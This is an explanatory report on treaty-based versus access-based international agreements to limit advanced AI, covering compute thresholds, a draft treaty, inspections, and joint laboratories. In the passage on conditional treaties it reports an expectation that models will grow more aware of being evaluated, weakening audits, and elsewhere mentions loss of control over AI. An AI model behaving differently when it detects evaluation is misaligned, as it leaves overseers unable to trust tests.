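# Treaty-based and incentive-based approaches to international cooperation on advanced AI

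## What are the two approaches, and how do they differ?

Governments and researchers have proposed international agreements on advanced AI because some of its dangers cross borders. People could misuse very capable general-purpose systems to mount cyberattacks or build biological weapons, and humans might lose control of the systems. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of proposals made since 2023, adds that the supply chain for AI hardware is global and that competing states may neglect safety to keep up.

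In the treaty-based approach, many states promise to limit AI development, inspectors check that they comply, and the members penalise any state that breaks its promise. In the incentive-based approach, several states run a joint AI research programme, and only states that accept and keep to limits on AI development may take part or use its results. Both are still proposals. The first legally binding treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's 2024 convention, concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, not the scale of AI training.

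The two approaches overlap, because a joint programme normally needs a founding treaty. They differ in why a government complies. Under the treaty-based approach it may fear a penalty, and under the incentive-based approach it may fear losing something it values.

### How a state joins a treaty, and how it leaves

A treaty is a written agreement between states that is binding under international law, and a multilateral treaty has more than two parties. A treaty may also be called a convention, protocol or charter, but much the same rules apply whatever the name. States wrote down these rules in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969).

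Joining a treaty usually takes several steps. After negotiators settle the text, governments sign it. Signing a major treaty obliges a government only to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose while it decides whether to be bound by the rules. Ratification is the formal act by which a state consents to be bound. The United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* explains that the gap between signing and ratifying gives a government time to win approval at home and pass the necessary laws. A state that took no part in the negotiations can often accede later, which has the same legal effect as ratification.

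Even then, the rules bind nobody until the treaty enters into force, typically when a fixed number of states have consented. Drafters can also require that these include particular kinds of state. Scholefield and colleagues think an AI safety treaty would be effective only if both the United States and China joined, so a cautious drafter might make their ratification a condition of entry into force.

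A treaty in force binds only the states that have consented to it, which are called parties or members. They must carry it out in good faith and cannot use their domestic law as an excuse for failing to do so. Any agreement on AI therefore has to get states to join (participation) and get members to keep the rules they have accepted (compliance).

Members can usually leave a treaty. If it has no exit clause, the United Nations convention by default bars withdrawal unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies such a right. A state withdrawing on either ground must give at least twelve months' notice. START, the nuclear arms treaty that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, had an exit clause that let a party withdraw on six months' notice if "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier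 AI* (2026) treats START as perhaps the closest existing parallel to a limit on frontier AI. But six months is a long time in this field, since the computation behind the largest AI models has doubled roughly every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

No world authority stands above states to make them obey. The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute only if the states involved have accepted its jurisdiction. The UN Security Council can order sanctions or authorise force, but the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, can each veto such measures. Responding to a violation is therefore mostly up to the treaty's other members. If one member seriously breaches a multilateral treaty, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows the others to suspend or end it by unanimous agreement, either towards the violator or for everyone.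 A single member may suspend its own obligations if the breach radically changes every member's position.

This is an awkward remedy for a limit on dangerous AI, since members would respond to one state's reckless training run by freeing themselves to do the same. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which considers agreements that states would verify through devices built into AI chips, describes the same threat, in which other states would probably stop complying too and everyone would be in more danger. The threat may well deter a violator, but carrying it out hurts the states that do so. A treaty can name other penalties, and the access model already provides one, because members can shut a violator out of the programme while continuing to restrain themselves.

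### Public goods, club goods and free-riding

Suppose ten households live on an unlit private lane. Each lamp costs its buyer £100 and gives every household light worth £30, whether or not that household paid. If every household buys one, each gets £300 of light for £100, a gain of £200. But a household that buys none while the other nine each buy one gets £270 of light for nothing. Every household has this same reason not to buy, so the lane may stay dark.

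Economists call the lamplight a public good because nobody can stop a neighbour from enjoying it, and one person's enjoyment leaves no less for others. Letting others pay for such a good is called free-riding. A club good can also serve many people at once, but its owners can exclude others. A gated swimming pool is a club good until it gets crowded.

The households on the lane could solve their problem in two ways. They could sign a contract that fines any signatory who fails to buy a lamp. A fine of more than £70 is enough, because a lamp costs its buyer £100 and returns £30, but the contract doesn't bind a household that declines to sign. Alternatively, if the lane already has a shared pool, the households could give keys only to those that have bought a lamp. If swimming is worth £150 to the last household without a lamp, buying one leaves it £350 ahead, against £270 for staying out,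 so it buys. If swimming is worth only £50, buying leaves it £250 ahead, so it stays out. The key, like the fine, has to be worth more than £70 to the household. A household with its own pool would be the hardest to persuade.

The treaty model works like a contract and the access model like a key. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues list a stable climate, the eradication of a disease and a low risk of world war among international public goods. A lower risk of an AI catastrophe is also a public good. If the leading developers hold back from a dangerous system, they bear the costs, but even a country that promised nothing is safer. Blomquist and colleagues apply this reasoning to companies as well as states, since a firm pays for its own safety measures but captures only part of their value to the world.

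States tend to free-ride, but a state with enough at stake may provide a public good by itself, whatever others do. Economists call actors in that position a "privileged group". Blomquist and colleagues suggest that great powers could sometimes fill this role in AI safety, though they warn that uncoordinated moves may also contribute to a race.

Access to a laboratory is a club good because its members can exclude outsiders. Research results fit this description best. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), who propose a single international AI laboratory in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, point out that sharing a result with one more member costs little or nothing. Computer time fits less well, because an hour used by one member is unavailable to the others. A result also stops being a club good once someone publishes or steals it, because outsiders then have it too.

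The word "club" can be confusing here because in diplomacy it also refers to groups whose members already share political values. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) uses it this way for bodies such as the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, founded in 2020. Such groups reach decisions more easily, but Ho and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, caution that they may struggle to enlist other countries later. The access model instead bases entry on conduct, so any state that accepts the limits, including a rival, could in principle qualify.

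### Why agreements regulate computation

Most proposals would base a limit on training compute. During training, a developer's machines adjust a model's internal numbers by processing enormous quantities of data. Compute is the amount of arithmetic this takes, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) explains that FLOPS, by contrast, means floating-point operations per second and describes how fast the hardware runs.

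A compute threshold is a number of FLOP above which rules apply. The European Union's AI Act already has one. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and it gives the developer extra duties. The proposals for international agreements that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed would begin regulating at thresholds between 10^21 and 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range.

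One reason to count FLOP is that models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable, and greater capability can bring greater danger. This pattern isn't guaranteed to hold, so a threshold works best as a first filter that picks out models for closer examination. A threshold also spares most of the industry, since only a few companies can carry out training runs at the frontier, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) stresses.

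The rest of the case is practical, since chips are easier to track and restrict than algorithms, which can be sent by email. Sastry and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, describe compute as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". It is detectable because frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips, usually in large buildings with heavy power and cooling equipment. It is excludable because there are few sellers, and they can refuse to supply the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that one company, ASML, makes all the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that the most advanced chips require, and another, TSMC, fabricates almost all advanced logic chips. Chips can also be counted, if imperfectly. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips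 to the companies that own them.

A fixed compute threshold would permit more dangerous systems over time, though, because better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that this requirement has fallen about threefold a year. At that rate, a developer five years from now could match today's 10^24 FLOP model with about 4 × 10^21 FLOP. Existing thresholds also cover only training, and according to *Beyond Training* (2026), none attaches a duty to inference, the computation a finished model uses when it runs. Current laws also depend on figures that developers report about themselves, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out. Rival governments would probably not accept self-reporting, so much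 of the literature is about verification, the means by which members of an agreement check on each other.

### The two designs side by side

According to Koopmanschap and Barten, any agreement of this kind has three parts: rules, an institution to apply them, and technical means of checking compliance. Both approaches need all three. The table shows each approach in its pure form.

| | Treaty model | Access model |
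|---|---|---|
| What members promise | To keep AI training, and in some drafts AI research, within agreed limits | To keep within agreed limits and to support a joint research programme |
| What members receive | Other states' restraint, and so a lower risk of catastrophe | A lower risk of catastrophe, plus a share in the programme or its results |
| Who checks | International inspectors, members' own intelligence services, or both | Inspectors and intelligence services; the programme's managers also control who gets in |
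| What happens to a violator | Diplomatic pressure, sanctions or, in some drafts, forcible disruption of its AI project | Suspension or expulsion from the programme |
| What happens to an outsider | It has no duties under the treaty and still enjoys the lower risk, though members may refuse to sell it chips | It has no duties and still enjoys the lower risk, but it gets no access |

Few proposals use only one approach. Hausenloy and colleagues would create their laboratory by treaty, alongside a worldwide moratorium on comparable work elsewhere, so the access they offer depends on a prohibition that somebody has to enforce. Scher and colleagues draft a ban with inspectors and sanctions, but they also suggest offering reluctant states security benefits and access to AI infrastructure to persuade them to join.

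Several drafts in the review by Scholefield and colleagues combine the two approaches through a second, higher compute threshold, above which only a joint laboratory may train models. The reviewers reject this arrangement and recommend a treaty that gives an international laboratory no exemption from the rules. Without an exemption, the laboratory has less to offer its members because it can do nothing they could not do at home, but special permission to build the most powerful systems would make it a possible source of the danger the treaty exists to prevent.

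### Reserved access and general benefit-sharing

Many people who want to spread the gains from AI across the world do not intend to use them to secure compliance. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Clare, Manning and Dennis sort the possibilities by what a leading state or company would share: the resources for developing AI (chips, data, training for engineers), the use of finished systems, or the money that AI earns. Some advocates of sharing want faster growth in poor countries, some want those countries to depend less on foreign technology, and some want to make access conditional on common safety standards.

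Maas and Villalobos (2023), in *International AI Institutions*, similarly distinguish institutions that give unrestricted access from those that attach conditions. They cite Gavi, which supplies vaccines to poorer countries, as an example of unrestricted access, and the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear fuel bank as an example of conditional access.

A benefit belongs to the access model only if outsiders can't get it. If a joint laboratory offered its medical AI only to members, governments would have a reason to accept limits. Offering it to every country might be admirable, but it would not give them that reason. A programme can reserve some benefits for members and share others with everyone.

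Reserved access also comes in degrees. Scientists from a member state might work inside the laboratory and see how its systems are built. Sastry and colleagues describe a weaker form, in which businesses in participating countries can use a finished model over the internet while the model itself stays on the laboratory's computers. They also consider handing the trained model to licensed bodies in each country, which would give countries far more access and be much harder to reverse. Hausenloy and colleagues do not expect every member to see the internal research, but think economic benefits and greater safety would still be reason enough to join.

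All of this assumes that the laboratory has something states cannot easily get elsewhere. Clare and colleagues observe that users in more than 150 countries have downloaded openly available models hundreds of millions of times, and that the price of using advanced commercial models has been falling fast. A place in the programme is therefore valuable only to the extent that it gives members more than anyone can already get on the market.

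## How would a multilateral treaty on advanced AI work?

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, published the fullest draft of such a treaty, which has fifteen articles. They want to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task, until it can be done safely, which they think could take decades. They concede that governments do not yet have the will to sign and call their numbers best guesses.

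An inspector could not easily tell whether a project aims at superintelligence, so under the treaty any AI development that exceeds the limits without permission is presumed to be an attempt to build it. In practice, the treaty therefore consists of limits on computation, chips and research.

### The founding states and the inspecting body

The United States and China would start and run the agreement. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China paused, another developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. Scher and colleagues therefore want every country to join.

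The United States and China would both sit on an Executive Council, which could admit other members later. The council decides by consensus, so each member has a veto. It oversees the Coalition Technical Body, a permanent staff that tracks chips, monitors their use and decides which research is allowed. Other states can recommend amendments, but the council need not adopt them, and an amendment takes effect as soon as the council agrees on it. By joining, a country like Brazil would accept in advance whatever the United States and China later agree on.

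A related version, If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, spreads power more widely. Its council has fifteen seats, five for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for states that the other parties elect. It decides most questions by majority vote. Smaller states might find this fairer, but the United States and China could be outvoted on an inspection of their own laboratories, and it is hard to imagine either accepting that. Scher and colleagues argue that the smaller council reflects where power over AI lies and can change the rules faster.

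Taiwan needs special treatment because it makes most of the world's AI chips and its status is disputed. It is not a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, yet it lets the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect its nuclear sites under a three-way arrangement with the United States. The drafters would copy this arrangement.

### Limits on training

Developers could train models using less than 10^22 FLOP without approval. They would need approval to use between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and the treaty would ban training above 10^24 FLOP. The technical body could make exceptions, for example for medical technology or self-driving cars, unless a council member vetoed them.

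A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP covers post-training, or further training of a finished model. This limit applies to any further training of models that predate the treaty. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP, and developers had released many of them for anyone to download. Governments cannot recall those copies, but they can forbid large improvements to them. People could keep using existing models, including the most capable ones.

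### Finding the chips

Inspectors cannot enforce a limit on FLOP unless they know where the chips are. The treaty measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the speed of a single Nvidia H100 chip. Any group of chips above 16 units (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to be kept in a declared, monitored facility. Companies would keep ownership, although the owner of a small cluster might have to move it into a larger data centre and use it remotely.

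The drafters calculated the figure of 16 by assuming that developers use 8-bit arithmetic and keep the chips busy half the time, which works out at about 10^15 FLOP per second for each H100. Sixteen of them would take a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, so a cheat who stayed just under the limit could finish a small run but would take very long to finish a prohibited one. A thousand chips would reach 10^24 FLOP in twelve days, and 100,000 in less than three hours.

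Each state would have 120 days to find its clusters, bring them into declared facilities and submit a register, which it would then update every 90 days. The drafters expect to have clusters above 10,000 units under monitoring on the first day and those above 100 units by day 100. They expect to have the smallest ones under monitoring only by the second year, so a state acting in good faith could miss the 120-day deadline.

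The technical body would also track new chips from factory to data centre. Members would normally refuse to sell chips or chip-making equipment to non-members, and the council could cap annual production so that no state built up a stockpile and then left the treaty. Inspectors would use cameras, measure power use and rerun declared work to check what the chips in declared facilities were doing. They could also slow the connections between chips, since training needs much more data to pass between them than running a finished model does. If no method gave enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

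### Restrictions on research

The treaty would restrict research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It would also restrict methods for spreading training across unmonitored sites, and work on better AI chips. The technical body would classify each topic as either banned or controlled, and governments would monitor work on controlled topics. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain unrestricted.

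Each government would set its own penalties for researchers who broke the ban. The United States and China could interview scientists, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. The drafters estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough to make such monitoring conceivable. Their precedent is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even when a private citizen had worked it out.

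### One training run, from declaration to decision

Suppose Canada has joined the treaty, and a Canadian company wants to train a new language model with 3 × 10^23 FLOP. It has 1,000 H100s in a declared facility, so training would take about three and a half days.

Canada reports the training run to the technical body before it starts and hands over the training code and an estimate of the FLOP it will use. The body's staff examine the training data under supervision, and they can refuse the run if the company withholds any. They also compare the company's methods with a list of approved techniques. A new training method fails this check even if it is harmless, because it suggests that somebody has been doing restricted research.

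Two inspectors then come to the facility, one for the United States and one for China. Both must approve the run in writing, and either can refuse or demand changes. The draft lists no grounds for refusal and sets no deadline, so an inspector can block the run by doing nothing. In the version from If Anyone Builds It, silence for 30 days counts as approval, though the agency can extend this period.

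If both inspectors sign, training begins. The technical body can ask for copies of the partly trained model and order a pause if it finds worrying abilities. It can also test the finished model, partly to learn whether the thresholds are still low enough. The company keeps the model, and other states can access it only with the company's permission.

If the company instead wanted to spend the same 3 × 10^23 FLOP improving an existing model, the treaty would forbid it, because the limit on post-training is lower. Training a new model with 2 × 10^24 FLOP would require a special exception. Training one with 5 × 10^21 FLOP would need no approval, although inspectors would still monitor the cluster.

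Canada might well dislike this procedure, because the technical body must pass everything it learns to the American and Chinese governments, whose companies compete with the Canadian one. If Canada suspected that an inspector had refused for commercial reasons, it could complain to the council, but the same two governments sit on it.

### Suspected violations

Any member could request a challenge inspection, a visit at short notice to a site where it suspects forbidden work. The host state would have 24 hours to open the site. In the meantime, officials could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Each state would face at most 20 such inspections a year.

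Under the draft, the council must approve each inspection by consensus, even when the site belongs to a council member, so the United States and China could each block an inspection at home. The companion version would require only a simple majority. Scher and colleagues rely more on the two countries' intelligence services, which would carry out their own checks alongside the technical body.

A state under suspicion would have five days to explain itself. If the council found a violation, it could impose extra monitoring, demand that the state give up hardware or call for sanctions. The last resort would be what the drafters call protective actions, such as sabotaging a project by cyberattack, seizing chips or bombing a data centre. Except in an emergency, governments should first try measures such as trade restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council.

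Any single member with credible evidence could take protective action without the council's prior approval. It would have to publish its reasons and its conditions for stopping, and it could not annex territory. The other members promise not to retaliate, and the council reviews whether the action was necessary and proportionate. Members could also act against non-members, which have not agreed to these terms. The drafters argue that stating the threat explicitly makes it a better deterrent, but the provision also relies heavily on one government's interpretation of its own intelligence.

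### Changing the rules and leaving

The head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately if delay would be dangerous. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it, so either the United States or China could undo an emergency tightening by withholding its vote. All members would meet every three years to review the agreement.

A state could leave on twelve months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests, the same test as in START. During those months it would have to surrender its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment, or disable them under supervision. The drafters acknowledge that this goes further than the withdrawal terms they found in past treaties. A former member could also still face protective actions.

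These terms work only if the departing state cooperates. A government that decided to race could use its chips on the day it gave notice, and a large data centre would pass 10^24 FLOP within hours. Scher and colleagues point to North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building weapons despite sanctions. They suggest stronger options, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters, but leave them out of the treaty text.

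### A simpler cap and a conditional treaty

A shorter draft from two years earlier, Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), sets the same upper limit. It would have governments regulate AI above 10^21 FLOP and prohibit it above 10^24. The prohibition covers possession and use as well as development, so states would have to shut down the existing models that Scher and colleagues would leave running.

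Miotti's treaty would enter into force 60 days after any two states had ratified it, even if neither had an AI industry. Members would report their own large concentrations of chips and prepare emergency plans for halting a training run. They would also promise to negotiate in good faith over an international agency to enforce the rules. The treaty could therefore start quickly, but the ban would take effect before there were any international inspectors. Members would review the upper threshold every year in Geneva and could leave on six months' notice.

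Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty under which AI safety institutes would choose a compute threshold and examine every model above it, civilian or military. These institutes are government bodies that several countries have set up to test advanced models. They would have access to the models' internals and run tests at intervals during training. Developers might also have to present a safety case, a structured argument that the risks stay below a set level. The treaty would not ban training at any fixed level of compute, but if an institute judged the danger unacceptable, its government would have to make sure that development paused. A joint laboratory would face the same rules as other developers.

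In this system, the Canadian company would deal mainly with Canada's own institute, and no foreign inspector would have to sign. That makes the treaty easier to accept and leaves room for progress, but it relies heavily on the tests. The UK's institute has said that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe. They may also be getting less informative. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects models to become more aware of when they are being evaluated and current auditing methods to work less well.

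Governments would also have to trust one another's testers. An institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from its own country, because these tests require security clearances and deep access. China had no official national institute when Scholefield and colleagues wrote, although five Chinese organisations together did similar work.

The two sides disagree about what to do when nobody can tell whether a model is safe. Scholefield and colleagues would let training continue until an institute found an unacceptable risk. Scher and colleagues would stop training well before that point, because a dangerous model is much harder to control once it exists. If the tests are as weak as the testers admit, the case for stopping early is stronger, but the drawbacks of doing so are certain and immediate.

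### How the thresholds compare with training runs in 2026

The largest training run on record was for xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI estimates used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Larger runs have probably taken place, since many developers no longer publish how much compute they use and Epoch AI sometimes has to estimate it from a model's test scores.

The table compares this run with thresholds from the drafts above and from two other proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review. Tolga Bilge's treaty would allow only a joint laboratory to train above 10^23 FLOP, and the campaign group PauseAI proposes that regulation start at 10^25 FLOP. The last column uses Scher and colleagues' assumptions about chip speed.

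| Threshold | What happens above it | Grok 4's training compute, as a multiple | Time to reach it with 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 FLOP | National regulation (Miotti) | 500,000 | 10 seconds |
| 10^22 FLOP | Prior approval (Scher and colleagues) | 50,000 | Under 2 minutes |
| 10^23 FLOP | Joint laboratory only (Bilge) | 5,000 | 17 minutes |
| 10^24 FLOP | Ban (Miotti; Scher and colleagues) | 500 | Under 3 hours |
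| 10^25 FLOP | Regulation (PauseAI) | 50 | 28 hours |

A ban above 10^24 FLOP would therefore limit new general-purpose models to a five-hundredth of the compute used to train Grok 4. Scher and colleagues intend this reduction and compare it with the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the United States and other naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships. Their proposal is gentler in one way, because countries would keep the models they already have. The cost would fall mainly on companies that had bought chips to train the next generation of models.

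The longer a treaty is delayed, the stricter a fixed training compute threshold becomes relative to current practice. Epoch AI has found that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a two-year delay would make the threshold 25 times lower relative to the compute used for frontier models.

The times in the last column explain why the treaty would require approval before a run, because an inspector who noticed a suspicious run the next morning would be too late. They also explain the attention to chips. An entry in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that a single supplier, Broadcom, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, enough to fill 125,000 clusters of the largest size that owners could keep undeclared.

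Low thresholds would also cover models that nobody has counted. Epoch AI warns that the number of published models above 10^23 FLOP could easily be four times its projections. PauseAI's threshold would be much easier to administer, but it would let developers train models ten times larger than Scher and colleagues consider prudent.

### The objection that algorithms improve

The main objection to any compute threshold is that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. Scher and colleagues accept this objection and add that the limit on undeclared chips would have to fall as fast as the limit on training. A limit of sixteen H100s would fall to about five after one year and to fewer than two after two years. By the third year, a single H100 would exceed it. Eventually inspectors would have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong and perhaps impossible.

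Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed for a given level of ability to about a seventh, a gain that would ordinarily take roughly two years.

The drafters would ban research into better algorithms so that a fixed compute threshold continues to limit what models can do. They set the threshold low to leave a margin for advances that happen anyway, and the technical body would test newly approved models to see whether the margin was shrinking. The reasoning is coherent, but it makes the compute limit depend on the research ban, which is much harder to police because developing a new algorithm may take only a few people and ordinary computers.

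The draft lets people keep running existing models because, in August 2025, those models did not seem able to contribute much to AI research. Events since then have weakened that reasoning. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by October 2026 the company's AI agents could complete, unaided, 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, studied the AI company Anthropic and found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI doing AI research.

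A data centre could obey every limit on training and still use its existing models to search for better algorithms. Scher and colleagues anticipated this problem, writing that once AI could substantially automate its own development, governments would have to control the running of models as well as their training. That would require more intrusive inspections than their draft describes.

Another response is to measure something other than compute. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), Pachocki proposes using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next word or fragment of a text. Its logarithm is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each fragment that actually came next, so lower scores are better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's test and GPT-4 about 0.91, while models below 0.8 have shown transformative abilities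 in mathematics and cybersecurity. Pachocki wants AI companies to agree on levels they will not go below until they can monitor their models well enough.

A limit on perplexity would take account of better algorithms, as long as they improved prediction, but it would miss much of what happens after the first stage of training. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite almost three years of progress between them. Scores also depend on the test text and on how a model divides words into fragments, so rival governments would first have to agree on a common test. A developer can declare a FLOP budget before training begins, but inspectors can measure perplexity only once there is a model to test. For a treaty that depends on prior approval, perplexity would be more useful as a signal that the compute threshold needs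 to come down than as a replacement for the threshold.

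## How would joint research reserved for treaty members work?

Under the treaties just described, a government gains little besides other states' restraint. A joint laboratory would add a benefit that members could withdraw from a state that broke the limits. How much that state would lose depends on what the laboratory had been providing and whether the state could keep using it.

### Six kinds of access

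The table lists kinds of access from least to most sensitive. A state at the frontier here means the United States or China, while a state far behind has few AI chips and no leading developer. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them and enough chips can run the model.

| What members receive | Can the laboratory withdraw it? | Worth to a state at the frontier | Worth to a state far behind |
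|---|---|---|---|
| Research findings, such as a new drug | Only future findings | Modest, since its own researchers may soon match them | High, if it has the hospitals or industry to use them |
| Use of finished models over a monitored connection | Yes, at once | Low, unless the laboratory is well ahead | High, if commercial models are worse or cost more |
| Computing time | Yes, at once | Low | High for its universities and companies |
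| Places for its scientists | Yes, but they keep what they have learned | High, because they see what other countries are doing | Moderate, since the best may not come home |
| Model weights | No, once it has a copy | High, if the laboratory is ahead | High, if it has the chips to run them |
| Training methods | No | Very high, because it can use them on a large scale | Low, until it has more chips |

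The access that is easiest to withdraw is worth least to the United States and China, the countries whose restraint matters most. Threatening to suspend a member would therefore work better against a country that depends on the joint laboratory than against a rival that could continue the research alone.

A monitored connection is the easiest form of access to cut off, because the laboratory keeps the model and can stop answering a country's requests. The laboratory can also ration use. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, suggests limiting how often people can use the strongest models and giving them freer access to weaker versions. But governments may not want their tax offices to depend on a service that other members can vote to switch off. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, cite this danger as a reason not to rely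 on American or Chinese suppliers. Some of the benefit can also leak, because a user can train an imitation on the model's answers.

Computing time is almost as easy to cut off. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* describes a central pool of computing power that people could use remotely while its operators monitored what they ran. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that the United States has about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 per cent and the European Union 5 per cent. Access to the pool would therefore matter much more to Kenya, or even France, than to the United States.

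Scientists from a suspended country would lose access to MAGIC but would still know what they had learned there. MAGIC's staff would sign secrecy agreements backed by the threat of prison, along with clauses barring them from similar work after they left. These agreements would be hard to enforce against someone whose own government wanted their help.

Once a government has copied a model's weights, nobody can take them back. Brundage calls publishing a model's weights the strongest form of wide access because it "cannot be undone". He also considers sending countries secure, ready-made data centres that would run a model locally while protecting its weights.

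Training methods are the most sensitive, and even safety research can produce dangerous ones. For example, MAGIC's scientists might learn to get the same ability from a smaller model that is easier to understand. Someone else could then use the technique to make the largest models far more capable. Hausenloy and colleagues therefore propose vetting such results before sharing them, even with researchers from member countries.

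A suspended state would keep the methods it had already learned but lose access to new ones. Because AI advances quickly, this loss could be serious, provided that the laboratory kept producing results the state could not find elsewhere.

### Laboratories with a monopoly

MAGIC would be the only institution allowed to train models above 10^24 FLOP. Its members would make cloud companies block larger training runs and would check one another's enforcement. They would also refuse to sell AI chips and chip-making equipment to countries that stayed out or broke the rules.

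Any country could join the ban, but few people would see the most advanced research. Suppose Kenya joined. Kenyan researchers could apply to work at the laboratory, which would select staff for their expertise, screen them for conflicts of interest and security risks, and try to represent many countries. Kenya itself would have no right to see the internal research. It would mostly receive products, such as a medical discovery that had passed a safety review. Later it would receive a share of the income from general-purpose systems, but Hausenloy and colleagues give no formula for dividing it.

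These rewards might take a long time to arrive. MAGIC would start with models about as capable as existing ones and try to make them provably safe. It would build stronger models only after that, slowly, and would stop if it could not show that they were safe. This is sensible for a laboratory with no competitors, but a government that accepted the ban today might wait years for something it could not already buy.

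MAGIC would keep its computers off the internet and divide its researchers into separate groups. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest putting it in a neutral country such as Singapore. They concede that a single secretive laboratory could slow safety research by narrowing the range of ideas, and they consider a network of fewer than ten laboratories instead.

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, describes a more specific design, which is still a work in progress. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. Forethought calls the project "Intelsat for AGI", after the body that ran the first global satellite network. The founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands,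 Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would ban frontier training outside the project, which would hire one or more existing companies to build its models.

The United States would hold 52 per cent of the shares, and the other eight founders would together hold 15 per cent. Another 10 per cent would go to countries in good standing, and later members, including companies, could buy the remaining 23 per cent. Votes would be proportional to shares, but companies would have no votes. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model's weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders.

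The requirement for six founders may be the only real check on the United States' voting power. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent and their shares were not counted, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 votes, slightly more than two-thirds.

A country could benefit without joining the project. If it agreed to stop training frontier models, it would be in good standing and would get cheap but restricted use of the project's models, the right to trade in AI products, some shares, and a promise that the project would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. A country that refused would get none of these. This is close to a pure access model, because countries get the benefits in return for restraint.

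The free shares would be worth little unless the project made enormous profits. The project would divide half of these shares equally between countries and the other half by population. If 190 countries qualified, a country with 1 per cent of their combined population would own about 0.08 per cent of the project. It would receive roughly $760 million out of an annual profit of $1 trillion. Losing all trade in AI would probably hurt the country more than losing that income.

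None of this would restrain the United States much, because half the project's data centres would be on its soil. Forethought would therefore give the leader of each founding country a switch that could shut the data centres down. If the technology allowed it, the project would also encrypt the weights and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could use a model unless six of them agreed.

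Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, also wants a single leading project, but would not necessarily outlaw its rivals. Countries and companies would gradually merge their frontier work into one civilian effort, in steps small enough that nobody took a large risk at any one time. For example, one company might commit 1 per cent of its computing power, another would match it, and the first would then raise its share to 3 per cent. Eventually the joint project would be so far ahead that a small competitor could not catch up even by ignoring safety.

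He would like the United States to lead, with its closest intelligence allies and the countries most important to the chip industry joining early. He hopes every country will eventually take part, and thinks the members will soon have to address the question of China.

Members would begin by building chips and data centres secure enough to resist theft by the most capable attackers. They would then work out how to keep advanced AI safe before combining their efforts to make it more capable. They might also divide secret methods between teams so that no single leaker or departing member could take them all. Members would share the strongest AI with the world only at the end. Brundage suggests releasing commercial products and scientific discoveries before then to keep governments interested.

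### Laboratories that compete with companies

The other designs leave private companies free to build frontier models. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho and colleagues propose a Frontier AI Collaborative, a partnership between governments and industry. It could develop models itself or buy access from leading companies and pass it on, much as Gavi does with vaccines.

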